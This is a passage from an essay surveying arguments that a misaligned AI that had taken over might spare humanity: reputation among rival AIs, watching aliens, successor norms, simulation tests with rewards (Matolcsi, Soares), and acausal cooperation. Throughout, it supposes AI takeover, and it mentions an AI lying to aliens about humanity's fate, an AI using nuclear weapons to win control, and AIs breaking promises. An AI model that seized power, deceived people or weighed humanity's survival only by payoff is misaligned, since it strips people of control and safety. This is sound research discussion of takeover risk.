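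But other powerful AIs might not learn much from how an AI treats the weak. If it kills people because they can't fight back, that doesn't show how it would treat a strong AI that can. In the nineteenth century the United States repeatedly broke treaties with Native American nations, and European investors kept lending to it. Likewise, people rarely refuse to do business with someone for eating pigs.

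A witness would have more reason to care if it might become weak itself. When several AIs are improving quickly, this year's leader could be far behind next year, so it would want to know how its rivals treat those who fall behind. Reputation should protect people best when there are several powerful AIs and their ranking keeps changing. It would do little to protect them if there were one dominant AI, or a few that felt secure in their positions.

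Sparing Earth would also be weak evidence of good character, because it might take only a billionth of an AI's resources, and a treacherous AI could give that up as easily as a trustworthy one. If almost every AI spared the planet it came from, doing so would earn little trust, but an AI that didn't would stand out as dangerous, which would still be a reason to spare Earth. That reason would disappear if almost every AI cleared its planet, because other AIs wouldn't then see clearing Earth as a sign of danger.

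A bad reputation deters wrongdoing only if the wrongdoer suffers from it. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition kept what it had confiscated and used it to find more victims. Something similar could happen if many AIs shared control of the Solar System and the ones that wanted Earth's matter weren't the ones that needed trading partners.

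Witnesses might also fight an AI that attacked people, as well as refuse to trade with it. Chakrabarti raises the possibility that another group of people has already built an AI that shares human values and is hiding. The attacking AI couldn't be sure of defeating it.

### Aliens met later

An AI that spread through space might meet a civilisation as powerful as itself. Chakrabarti argues that these aliens would judge the AI partly by what it had done to Earth. They may already be watching Earth or have received its radio signals. The AI couldn't hide signals sent in the 1950s, which are now about 70 light years away.

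Chakrabarti borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that life may have begun on one planet and spread to several others, including Earth. Alien civilisations on those other planets would be distantly related to life on Earth, and might resent an AI that had destroyed it. Their preference would not be impartial, but it would give the AI a self-interested reason to spare Earth.

Chakrabarti also argues that leaving Earth alone is safer than changing it. If aliens are watching, they have allowed life here to continue, so they presumably don't object to it. The AI has no evidence about how they would react if it destroyed all life or took planets apart. This is reasonable, but if they have been watching for long enough, they have also let several mass extinctions happen.

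The argument requires only that more aliens would punish an AI for destroying Earth's life than for sparing it. Most of them could be indifferent to that life, perhaps because they are themselves AIs that destroyed their makers. There is little apparent reason to punish an AI for leaving one planet alone, so the possibility of punishment seems to favour sparing Earth slightly. An AI that expected never to meet other agents would ignore this possibility, since agents with no causal contact with it can't reward or punish it in this way.

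The AI might also lie and tell the aliens that humanity had killed itself in a nuclear war, which the radio signals would make quite believable.

### Successors and distant copies

In a story by the Brothers Grimm, a couple make the husband's old father eat from a wooden bowl behind the stove, because his hands shake and he has broken a dish. One day they find their small son fitting pieces of wood together. He says he is making a trough for his parents to eat from when he grows up. They start to cry and bring the old man back to the table.

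Chakrabarti offers an AI a similar reason to spare people. The AI may build successors cleverer than itself, or send copies of itself to distant stars. A copy a thousand light years away would have to wait two thousand years for an answer to a question, and its goals might drift in the meantime. By sparing humanity, the AI could help establish a norm that created agents don't destroy their makers unless they have overriding reasons.

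The boy in the story was copying his parents, but an AI's successor might not copy the AI that made it. A more promising mechanism is a rule under which each generation spares its makers only if they spared theirs. An AI that expected its successor to follow this rule would have to spare people to be safe. The successor would follow it too, because its own successors would judge it the same way, so no generation would need to care about the others.

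But other rules are just as stable. If every generation destroys its makers whatever they have done, no generation gains anything by sparing its own. The better rule can also fail if some generation knows it will have no successors. That generation has nothing to fear, so it can destroy its makers even if they behaved well. If its makers foresee this, they have no reason to behave well either, and neither does any generation before them.

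An AI might have better ways to protect itself than relying on this norm, such as building loyal successors or never building anything stronger than itself. The norm would matter most to an AI that couldn't be sure what its successor would want. People are in roughly that position now, but a more capable AI might be better at controlling what it builds.

Still, the norm wouldn't need to be very effective. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a successor will one day be able to destroy the AI, and sparing people raises the AI's chance of surviving in that case by one in a thousand. The expected benefit is a hundred-thousandth of everything the AI has, or ten thousand times a billionth. But it is doubtful whether sparing people would have any such effect. In a note to the letter, Chakrabarti says that ideas about norms come from short-lived humans who think alike and live close together,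 and will probably not apply to an AI without significant changes.

Like the argument from gratitude, this argument supports protecting only the AI's makers. The norm would protect whales too only if it covered everyone the AI had displaced.

### The golden rule for the powerful

Many of these arguments suggest a version of the golden rule, that an agent should treat weaker agents as it would want a stronger one to treat it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies a similar test to people in an essay on how they should treat AIs with different values. He imagines aliens who discover that they are about to create humans, and says people should try to be the sort of agents these aliens wouldn't have to fear.

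The rule gives odd results if an AI takes it literally. The sand-counter would want a stronger agent to help it count sand, but whales don't want help counting sand. The sand-counter has to apply the rule more abstractly. Since it would want a stronger agent to let it pursue its own goals, it should let whales pursue theirs. Even in this form, the rule doesn't protect an oak tree unless trees have goals.

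The rule is more useful for deciding who counts. Carlsmith imagines aliens who dismiss people because human minds lack a feature the aliens call "schmonsciousness". Most people would think this unfair. An AI that ignored people's interests because they think too slowly, or aren't conscious in the way it is, would be making the same kind of excuse. A stronger agent could find a similar excuse for ignoring the AI.

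People don't follow the rule very well themselves. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common, although many animals can suffer. Chakrabarti answers that many people oppose it and that humanity is still improving. The rule doesn't make the AI's duties depend on how people have behaved, since it tells the AI to do as it would want others to do. But an AI that preferred to treat people as they have treated others would have many examples of bad treatment to follow.

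The golden rule, like Kant's test of willing a principle for everyone, does little to influence an AI that is sure it will always be the strongest, unless something else leads it to imagine being weaker.

### Choosing without knowing who will be strong

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, their talents or even what they wanted from life. The same test can apply to positions of power. Suppose an agent has to choose between two rules without knowing whether it will be a dominant AI or one of the creatures at that AI's mercy, with equal odds of each. Under one rule the strong take everything, and under the other they leave the weak a billionth.

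The choice depends on whether extra resources are worth less to those who already have more. If they are always worth the same, the weak gain exactly what the strong lose, and the agent should be indifferent. But for most creatures the first meal matters far more than the thousandth. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, the weak gain about 60,000 times as much from the second rule as the strong lose, so the agent should choose to leave the weak something.

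This suits humans better than the sand-counter, which values the billionth grain as much as the first and so would be indifferent between the rules. An AI whose goal required all the resources would prefer the first rule, despite the risk of ending up with nothing. If the veil also hid the agent's goals, as Rawls intended, the agent would have to consider that it might be a whale and need only an ocean.

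An AI that was already dominant might ask why this argument should matter to it. Someone whose house didn't burn down last year can agree that insurance would have been sensible and still refuse to pay for that year's cover now. The veil of ignorance represents an idea of fairness, so an AI that didn't care about fairness would have no reason to follow the rules it would have chosen behind it.

Sometimes, however, the ignorance is real. While several AIs are about equally capable, none can be sure which will win, so they might all agree that the winner will spare the losers. They would need a way to make this promise binding even on a winner that nobody could challenge. For example, they might all agree to change their own goals so that whichever one won would want to keep the promise.

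### A rule that leaves out the weak

AIs that made such an agreement wouldn't have to include people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on how to claim land in Africa without going to war with each other. No African state took part. The agreement was useful to the powers because each could harm the others, and most Africans couldn't harm any of them enough to be included.

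A group of powerful AIs could agree to follow the golden rule only towards those able to join the agreement. Each member might treat the others well and want a stronger agent to treat it the same way. The agreement would give each member the protection it wanted, but it would not protect whales, which cannot join.

Most adult humans are "able to join" if that means they can understand an agreement and keep it. But if it means they can make the other members worse off by refusing, humans may not qualify for long. The members would prefer the second meaning, since they gain nothing by making promises to those who can't threaten them.

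But a member that might fall behind has a reason to prefer the first meaning. If some AIs keep improving, one that is powerful enough to join today may be helpless in a century, and under the second meaning it would lose its protection just when it needed it. A rule based on an ability the AI will keep would serve it better. The ability to make and keep agreements is an obvious candidate, and a group that chose it would have to let humans in or invent an exception to keep them out.

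This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the members are worried enough about their own futures. The group could also choose to keep members who become weak because they were once strong, which would still leave out people, who never were. Whales and beetles can't make agreements at all, so they would need a rule that protected them for some other reason.

### Living alongside different values

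Carlsmith thinks that human ethics already contains such a reason. Decent people give some weight to what others want, even when they don't share those people's values and could safely ignore them. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their houses, gardens and warehouses with them. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. It objects only when somebody crosses a boundary, for example by killing or stealing.

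An AI could apply the same norms to people and still count sand, as long as the sand wasn't theirs. It wouldn't have to come to value what people value. In this respect Carlsmith's approach requires less of an AI than most moral theories do. Like individual rights, it would stop the AI from replacing people with happier minds. Respect for boundaries also covers people's freedom to run their own affairs, as well as their lives.

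Carlsmith doesn't claim that most intelligent agents would come to accept these norms. He admits that their practical benefits often depend on the parties having roughly equal power, though he thinks people and AIs may go through important stages when their power is roughly equal. After those stages, he sees little besides ethics that would make a powerful AI respect a boundary. His argument shows that an AI could be nice to people without sharing their goals, but it doesn't give the sand-counter a reason to be nice.

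The boundaries are also unclear. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory and leaves the question open. If they don't, an AI could respect every human's property and still take the open ocean. The AI would also have to decide who owns the sunlight just outside the atmosphere, which nobody has needed to claim.

Even if everyone agreed on the boundaries, an AI could acquire most of the planet without crossing one. Carlsmith imagines his paperclip-lovers becoming the most powerful group on Earth through honest trade, while everybody else keeps a secure and ample place to live. But a free market wouldn't guarantee them such a place. An AI could offer each landowner a price that was hard to refuse, and those who sold would have to live on whatever land was left. To keep forests and farmland from disappearing, people would have to bar the sale of enough of the planet while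 they still owned it.

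## The possibility that the AI is in a simulation

An AI that controlled the whole planet would have nobody on Earth left to fear, but it might wonder whether it was in a simulation. A more powerful civilisation could have simulated Earth to find out how a new AI treats the people on it. If so, the AI might benefit from treating people the way that civilisation wants.

### Bostrom's argument

The suspicion of being in a simulation goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He assumed that a computer program could have experiences like ours, and that an advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of simulations of its ancestors. He concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours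 lives in a simulation.

An AI has more reason than a person to suspect that it is in a simulation, because developers routinely put AIs in artificial situations to see what they will do. The argument applies to any AI that can't tell a simulated Earth from a real one, whether or not the AI is conscious.

### From a threat to a payment

Nelson's 2007 promise to test rogue AIs in a simulation was an early attempt to use this uncertainty. His blog, which includes *Adam Elga on deterrence*, explains the idea with a coin toss. Alice can build a friendly AI, but Bob would build a selfish one by mistake, and nobody knows which of them is the better engineer. They toss a coin to decide who builds their AI. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build Bob's AI inside a simulation of the world in which Bob won. Bob's AI will then see the same things whoever wins.

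Suppose Bob's AI scores 1 if it takes over the real world with no regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable freedom. If it is in Alice's simulation and mistreats the simulated people, Alice's AI will switch it off, for a score of 0. Bob's AI then does better to leave people reasonable freedom if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is more than one in a thousand.

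Nelson found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, Dr Evil learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, so Elga concludes that he should surrender, though Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga would not have surrendered in Dr Evil's place.

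Unlike payments, threats have the weakness that an AI might adopt a policy of never giving in to them, so that nobody would gain by making one. If Alice foresaw this, she would have no reason to build the simulation.

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked whether an AI that didn't share people's goals could still be a good successor to them, a question that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later took up. He considered a test in which people might simulate a civilisation until it could hand its own world to another simulated civilisation, and give it control of the real world only if it was willing to hand over its own. One difficulty is that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one running it, so each test could only examine a civilisation smaller than the examiner's. But a civilisation that suspected it was in such a test would have a reason to treat weaker beings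 as its examiners would like to be treated.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans commit to rewarding AIs that spare them. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they should use a little of what they gain to simulate societies that are about to build AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch whether it passes a test. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

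A paperclip maximiser that passes the test gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Matolcsi admits that this isn't a trick, despite his title. People in worlds where humanity succeeds give up resources to save people in worlds where it fails.

The AI has to alter its code early, before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. Later, as it spreads across galaxies that nobody would bother to simulate, it may become sure that its world is real, but by then its new code will prevent it from harming anyone on Earth.

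### Two calculations

Matolcsi gives no formula, but the reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose civilisations like ours build an aligned AI, one that shares their values, with probability *a*, and otherwise lose control to a misaligned one. Suppose also that each successful civilisation runs *N* tests. On average, there are *aN* tests and 1 − *a* real takeovers per civilisation. A misaligned AI that can't tell the difference should therefore think that the probability that it is in a test is

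aN / (aN + 1 − a).

If *a* is 0.01 and *N* is 1,000, the AI should put the probability that it is in a test at 10/10.99, or about 91 per cent, even though only one civilisation in a hundred succeeds.

This doesn't yet show that it should spare anyone. A paperclip maximiser that cares about the total number of real paperclips has to compare what sparing people would gain and lose outside the simulations. Let *f* be the share of its resources that a successful civilisation pays out to AIs that pass, and *c* the share that a real AI gives up by sparing Earth. If both control about the same amount, sparing pays when

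a × f > (1 − a) × c.

If *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and *a* is 0.01, then *f* has to be more than about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in 22 million.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of tests. More tests make the AI more likely to be in one, but they also divide the same budget among more AIs. The paperclip maximiser values a thousand tests that each give a thousandth of the budget the same as one test that gives all of it. So an AI could be 91 per cent sure that it was in a test and still do better by taking the planet, if the total reward were too small.

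| Chance that a civilisation succeeds | AI's credence that it is in a test (N = 1,000) | Share that successful civilisations must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 91% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 9% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.45 |

In the discussion below Matolcsi's essay, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a misaligned AI that had won could also simulate its own early life many times and let the copies do as they pleased. If each victorious AI ran 1,000 of these simulations, the credence in the example would fall from 91 per cent to 1 per cent. But the second calculation would not change, because the friendly civilisations would still offer as much. Matolcsi replied that simulations take few resources and that what matters is who offers more.

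The number of tests matters to an AI that wants only its own survival. If it is 91 per cent sure that harming people will get it switched off, it should be very careful not to harm them. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival only if it handed power to an AI that shared human values. It would have a 50 per cent chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily. Greenblatt doubts that humans could get that much from the AI while offering so little, since every other civilisation would also be making offers to an AI so easily deterred.

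### How often do civilisations succeed?

Soares thinks *a* may be far lower than people's own uncertainty suggests. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, somebody who doesn't know which it has should give heads a 50 per cent chance, yet every toss will come out the same way. Similarly, people might give humanity a 20 per cent chance of aligning AI when the problem is actually so hard that almost no version of our civilisation solves it. Hardly any versions could then use their resources to save the rest.

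He puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If humanity needed 75 independent events to go its way, each with a 50% chance, it would succeed in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors traded everything they owned, they would struggle to get a single star for humans in the other branches.

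Matolcsi answers that the civilisations rewarding the AI needn't have split off from ours recently. One that diverged 200 years ago would do, as long as it was similar enough to think of the same plan. Soares objects that these more distant civilisations would have far more doomed populations to rescue. But there would also be more of these civilisations, and the argument depends on the ratio of successes to failures.

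Greenblatt argued that if Soares's life's work reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, and tiny random events decided whether Soares was born, then luck must matter more than the figure of 4 × 10²² implies. That seems right, but even at one success in ten billion, with the same value of *c*, the survivors would have to hand over four and a half times everything they had.

Soares later conceded part of his disagreement with Matolcsi while they were arranging a bet on it. He had argued that simulators couldn't guess accurately enough which doomed civilisations existed, but he came to accept that they could watch for real ones in their own region of space and use those instead. He still thinks the scheme amounts to hoping that an AI will sell us to aliens.

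### When sparing people is a bigger sacrifice

The compensation also has to cover any delay. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, and thinks rival aliens could raise the loss to at most one hundred-millionth. If sparing people delayed the AI by a year at the higher rate, and *a* were 0.01, successful civilisations would have to give about a millionth of their resources. Matolcsi thinks they could quite easily give a ten-millionth, which would cover a delay of about a month.

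Compensating an AI for restraint during a fight for control would take much more. If restraint lowered its chance of winning by one in 10,000, a successful civilisation would have to offer about 1 per cent of everything it had. Matolcsi accepts that his argument wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that would help it take over, though the AI would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea.

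### Would the AI believe it?

Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could rule out being in a simulation, since simulators who controlled much of the universe could interfere with its senses and even its thoughts. If a software simulation wouldn't fool it, they could build real planets under fake skies. The rules of the test also forbid the AI to investigate, so if it builds a smarter successor to look for flaws, or sends out probes to see how much universe there is, it fails before it learns the answer. An AI that wasn't in a simulation could break this rule without being punished, but it wouldn't know that it wasn't in one.

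But the AI might give this possibility no weight. Nelson feared that engineers who believed their own world was real would program the AI to assume the same, or that AIs might evolve to assume it because it was useful. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with no patience for such arguments wouldn't be clever enough to take over, but he admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up anything because of a simulation argument. One of his commenters thought the approach assumed that an AI would be confused by this kind of reasoning in the same way humans are.

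The argument can still apply to an AI that cares only about base reality, the world that contains the simulations and isn't one itself, because the ten planets are in base reality if the simulators are. The AI might still reason that it should act as if it weren't in a simulation, since it could then take the whole reachable universe and its choices would matter far more. But it can spare Earth without giving up the rest of the universe, so it only has to weigh one planet if it isn't in a simulation against ten if it is.

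An AI that wanted to count the sand on the particular Boracay in front of it would have no use for the planets, so the simulators would have to offer it something else, such as more time on the beach.

### Other simulators with other wishes

Some simulators might reward an AI for destroying humanity. Suppose a share *b* of civilisations would give the AI a share *g* of their resources for doing so. The AI should then spare people only if a × f − b × g is greater than (1 − a) × c. If the hostile simulators were as common and as generous as the friendly ones, the two rewards would cancel out and the AI should take the planet.

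So the argument needs a reason to think that friendly simulators are more likely. Matolcsi reasonably suggests that the descendants of humans would be unusually interested in this moment in Earth's history. He also hopes that AIs will read his essay and take it as evidence that some humans really want to reward AIs for being kind to people. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, had seen no particular reason to expect that simulators would do this. The simulators might even belong to what Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the entities whose preferences dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos, and might care about something else entirely.

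Other bidders could outbid humanity without being hostile to it. In Soares's example, an AI in another world offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns one of its own planets into staples. Matolcsi expects humans to win most of these auctions, because many people would give up a large number of empty planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally won't give up more than it gets.

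### Would anyone keep the promise?

By the time the simulators have to reward the AI, it has already done what they wanted, so they gain nothing by rewarding it. They are like a man who promised to pay a driver for a ride out of the desert and is now out.

Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, doubts that anyone alive today can bind their future selves. Matolcsi compares his promise to a child's vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he grows up rich, and thinks the adult would probably keep it. Wei Dai thinks the adult would ignore it, and adds that even so small a fraction could matter a lot to future people who value every extra galaxy as much as the last.

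Uncertainty about the promise weakens the incentive without removing it. If the AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will keep their word, people have to offer twice as much to give it the same incentive, which in the example is still only about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of their resources.

Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion, isn't sure he would want to make the trade even if he could, because a successful civilisation could build another Earth more easily. But Matolcsi wants to save his friends and their children, and a new planet with other people on it wouldn't do that. Habryka's objection would be a good one if the aim were to have as many living Earths as possible.

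Ordinary deals with an AI have the opposite problem, that the AI may not keep its side. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web page for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, considers letting a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a large share of the universe. The AI would probably not value promises for their own sake, so it would have no reason to keep its promise once it was strong. Soares argues that people could make such a deal safely only if they understood the AI's mind well enough to tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, and that anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead. In Matolcsi's tests, by contrast, the AI acts before it is rewarded, and the simulators have superintelligent help in checking its code.

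### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward would be infinite and the sacrifice small. Under the simulation argument, an AI would likewise give something up for the sake of unseen beings who may reward it later. A standard reply to Pascal is that there may be another god who rewards unbelievers. The simulation argument has the same problem, because the simulators may be hostile.

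Another reply is that someone who accepts any wager of this kind can be talked into almost anything. A stranger could demand an AI's last planet in return for a trillion planets in some higher reality, and raise the offer whenever the AI called the payoff unlikely. Greenblatt suspects that AIs easily swayed by simulation arguments would lose everything to others who used this trick.

The basic version of Matolcsi's offer doesn't depend on such extreme odds. If one civilisation in a hundred succeeds, the offer gives the AI about a 1 per cent chance of a modest, finite reward, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. An AI that ignored every probability below one in a million could still accept the offer.

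The resemblance to Pascal becomes closer as *a* gets smaller. If *a* is below about one in two billion, the friendly civilisations would have to give up more than everything they had. Matolcsi suggests simulating universes much smaller than the real one, so that an AI would suspect that the world outside was vastly larger. A tiny share of that world might then be worth more than everything the AI could see. The sums would work again, but only because the AI had assumed that the outside world was large enough.

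### Survival without a good life

An AI that took the offer seriously would have a reason to do what the simulators rewarded and nothing more. Matolcsi has published a rough list of rewards. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, less a deduction in proportion to how many it killed while taking over. He would give it two planets for permanently leaving some people alive and free, and the same for killing everyone but running conscious copies of them on computers. Another ten would be available for improvements to Earth that future humans approved of and the inhabitants didn't really mind.

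The AI would have to keep whatever people needed to live, but whales aren't on the list. It might lose nothing by letting them die out, unless it guessed that the simulators cared about them. Matolcsi does mention reducing animal suffering as one of the improvements he might reward.

He thinks an AI could guess well enough what the simulators wanted, since predicting what will win human approval is much like what it did in training. But if the AI expected them to reward it only for letting people survive, it would have no reason to cure diseases or prevent famines, and a rule against harming people wouldn't require it to. People also wouldn't control their own future beyond Earth, because the AI would take the rest of the universe and stop them from ever building a rival.

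If the buyers were aliens, people might not even get the quiet life Matolcsi has in mind. Soares accepts that some aliens might buy us and treat us well because they hoped others would do the same for them. But he thinks many would have other purposes, and he expects the result to be strange rather than nice.

The tests could also cause suffering. A convincing simulation of Earth during an AI takeover might contain eight billion frightened people, so a civilisation that ran 1,000 tests would put eight trillion people through it. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or imitations that felt nothing. If that proved impossible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed. Since the number of tests makes no difference to an AI that counts only resources, a civilisation that cared about these people could run very few.

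## Cooperation with distant civilisations and cosmic norms

An AI might be sure that its world was real and that nobody stronger would ever reach it. Other civilisations could still exist, too far away to exchange signals with the AI or punish it for what it did to Earth. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the AI could cooperate with them even so, because its own choices would be evidence about theirs, and they call this acausal cooperation. If any of those civilisations cared about life like ours, the AI might have a reason to leave Earth alone.

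### Playing against a copy

The idea starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two players who can't communicate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a version of this game for dollars. Each made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while fourteen defected and earned $43 each. If they had all cooperated, each would have earned $57. Hofstadter thought they should have worked this out. They were all clever people with the same problem, so each could expect the others to reason the same way and reach the same answer. Each therefore only had to decide whether it was better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. He called this reasoning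 superrationality.

Gloor (2017) explains in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* that two reasoners following the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. The argument doesn't require one reasoner's choice to change the other's.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its possible actions would cause. One player's choice has no effect on the other's, so a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of itself, and both copies get 1 point. Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares how well it would expect to do if it learned that it had taken each action. Learning its own choice would tell it that its copy had made the same choice, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

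The other player needn't be an exact copy. Let *p* be the probability that it makes the same choice as the evidential reasoner. Cooperating is then worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. The evidential reasoner cooperates if

3p > 5 − 4p,

which means that *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

An agent using updateless decision theory follows whichever policy would have looked best before it learned what position it was in. Suppose two similar AIs are about to fight for a planet with even odds, and each would like the winner to leave the loser a share. A winner that reasons causally keeps everything, but an updateless winner hands over the share because, before the fight, it would have wanted both AIs to have that policy. Soares and Yudkowsky developed a similar theory, functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were settling what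 its decision procedure does wherever that procedure runs.

These newer theories are controversial. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report on an article by Yudkowsky and Soares that the journal rejected, a philosopher argues that their account is wrong, not just unfamiliar to academics. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent that does well by such a theory's standards won't necessarily acquire more resources than its rivals. Competition might therefore not favour AIs that reason this way, and the AI that took over Earth could be a causal reasoner with no interest in its distant copies.

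### A very large universe

Nobody on Earth may reason much like a superintelligence, but the universe could be enormous. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that if space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. In such a universe, some agents would reason much as the AI does but want quite different things.

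Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combined this possibility with superrationality. If an agent takes the values of distant superrational agents into account, they are more likely to take its values into account. This is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it involves no messages or bargaining. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the idea, recommends that an agent benefit the values of other agents who practise ECL whenever it can do so more efficiently than it can benefit its own.

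Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates how large the gains from cooperation could be. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. If they all choose simulations, each person gets 1,000 units of value. If they all choose happy civilisations, each gets a million. Someone who switches alone gets only 1. But an evidential reasoner should switch if doing so is evidence that about a thousand of the others, or one in a thousand, will switch too.

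Much of the work on ECL is advice for people who build AI. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that ECL makes influencing how AI treats alien civilisations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* considers ways to make even a misaligned AI treat these civilisations better, such as keeping it from being spiteful or unwilling to compromise. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that future decision-makers will be better placed to practise ECL than people today, because they will know more about which other values exist and will be deciding what to do with the universe.

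An AI that followed all this advice might be considerate to aliens and still do nothing for people on Earth.

### What would have to be true for Earth

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could protect life on Earth only if some distant agents with resources cared about life like ours and the AI's choice was evidence about what those agents would do.

For this argument to work, distant agents may need to care about creatures that already exist on planets they can't reach, and not just about life in general. An agent that only wants the universe to contain happy creatures can create them at home, which is simpler than getting an AI in another galaxy to keep some alive. Many people do care about existing individuals. Someone who hears about a famine abroad doesn't think that having more children at home would be as good as saving the victims. If distant agents feel the same about us,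 only the AI on Earth can give them what they want.

The AI's choice also has to be connected to the choices of distant civilisations. Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe. It has to decide whether to spare a planet for the sake of strangers who like living things, and the strangers have to decide whether to make paperclips for the sake of AIs that like paperclips. These questions are similar, so agents who reason alike might answer them alike. But the agents' situations and goals are very different, so the connection could be weak. The AI's choice would also give it no evidence about agents who have never considered evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because they would do the same thing whatever it decided.

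Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing Earth. Let *w* be the resources of the distant agents who care about life, compared with those of all the AIs like this one, and *s* the share that they might spend on paperclips in return. Finally, let *r* be how much the AI's sparing Earth raises the probability that they will. Sparing Earth then leads to more paperclips if

r × s × w > c.

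Suppose *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth. If the agents who care about life own a hundredth as much as the AIs, and might spend a millionth of it on paperclips, *r* must exceed 4.5 percentage points. That isn't absurd, but nobody knows how to estimate *r*. Any distant agents who would reward the AI for destroying life would also count against sparing it.

An AI that wanted only to count the sand on Boracay could ignore all this, because distant agents have no way to help it.

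### Kant again, and acausal norms

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has suggested that this sort of reasoning makes sense of Kant's rule to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. If an agent's choice is evidence about what all similar reasoners do, the agent has a practical reason to choose the principle it would like them all to follow.

Kant's test is harder for a dominant AI to dismiss in a large universe. An AI that is sure nobody can hurt it may accept the principle that the strong take what they want. But if the AI wants paperclips, some of the other agents that want paperclips are weak. If it takes everything from people, it should expect strong agents that reason as it does to take everything from weak paperclip-makers. This argument doesn't require anybody to care about biological life. However, the gain from sharing may be no larger than the loss. If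 every strong agent left the weak a billionth of its resources, strong paperclip-makers would lose about as much as weak ones gained, unless the weak ones could use the resources better. If the gain and loss were equal, an AI that counts every paperclip equally would be indifferent between sharing and taking everything.

Andrew Critch, in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that cooperation between distant agents would look more like norms that many kinds of reasoner could work out for themselves than like bargains between minds that simulate each other. One of his candidates is respect for boundaries, which would protect people and whales by forbidding the AI to kill them or take over their bodies. Distant agents could also guess this norm more easily than the details of a trade. But many agents wouldn't necessarily gain by following a norm that is easy to guess, and "ignore the weak" is just as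 easy to guess as "leave the weak alone".

### Why a rock gets nothing

Soares thinks many people have misunderstood what these theories imply. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he argues that agents cooperate to get more of what they value, not because they like cooperating or have fellow feeling for others who use the same theory. A paperclip maximiser, for example, cooperates only if it gets more paperclips that way.

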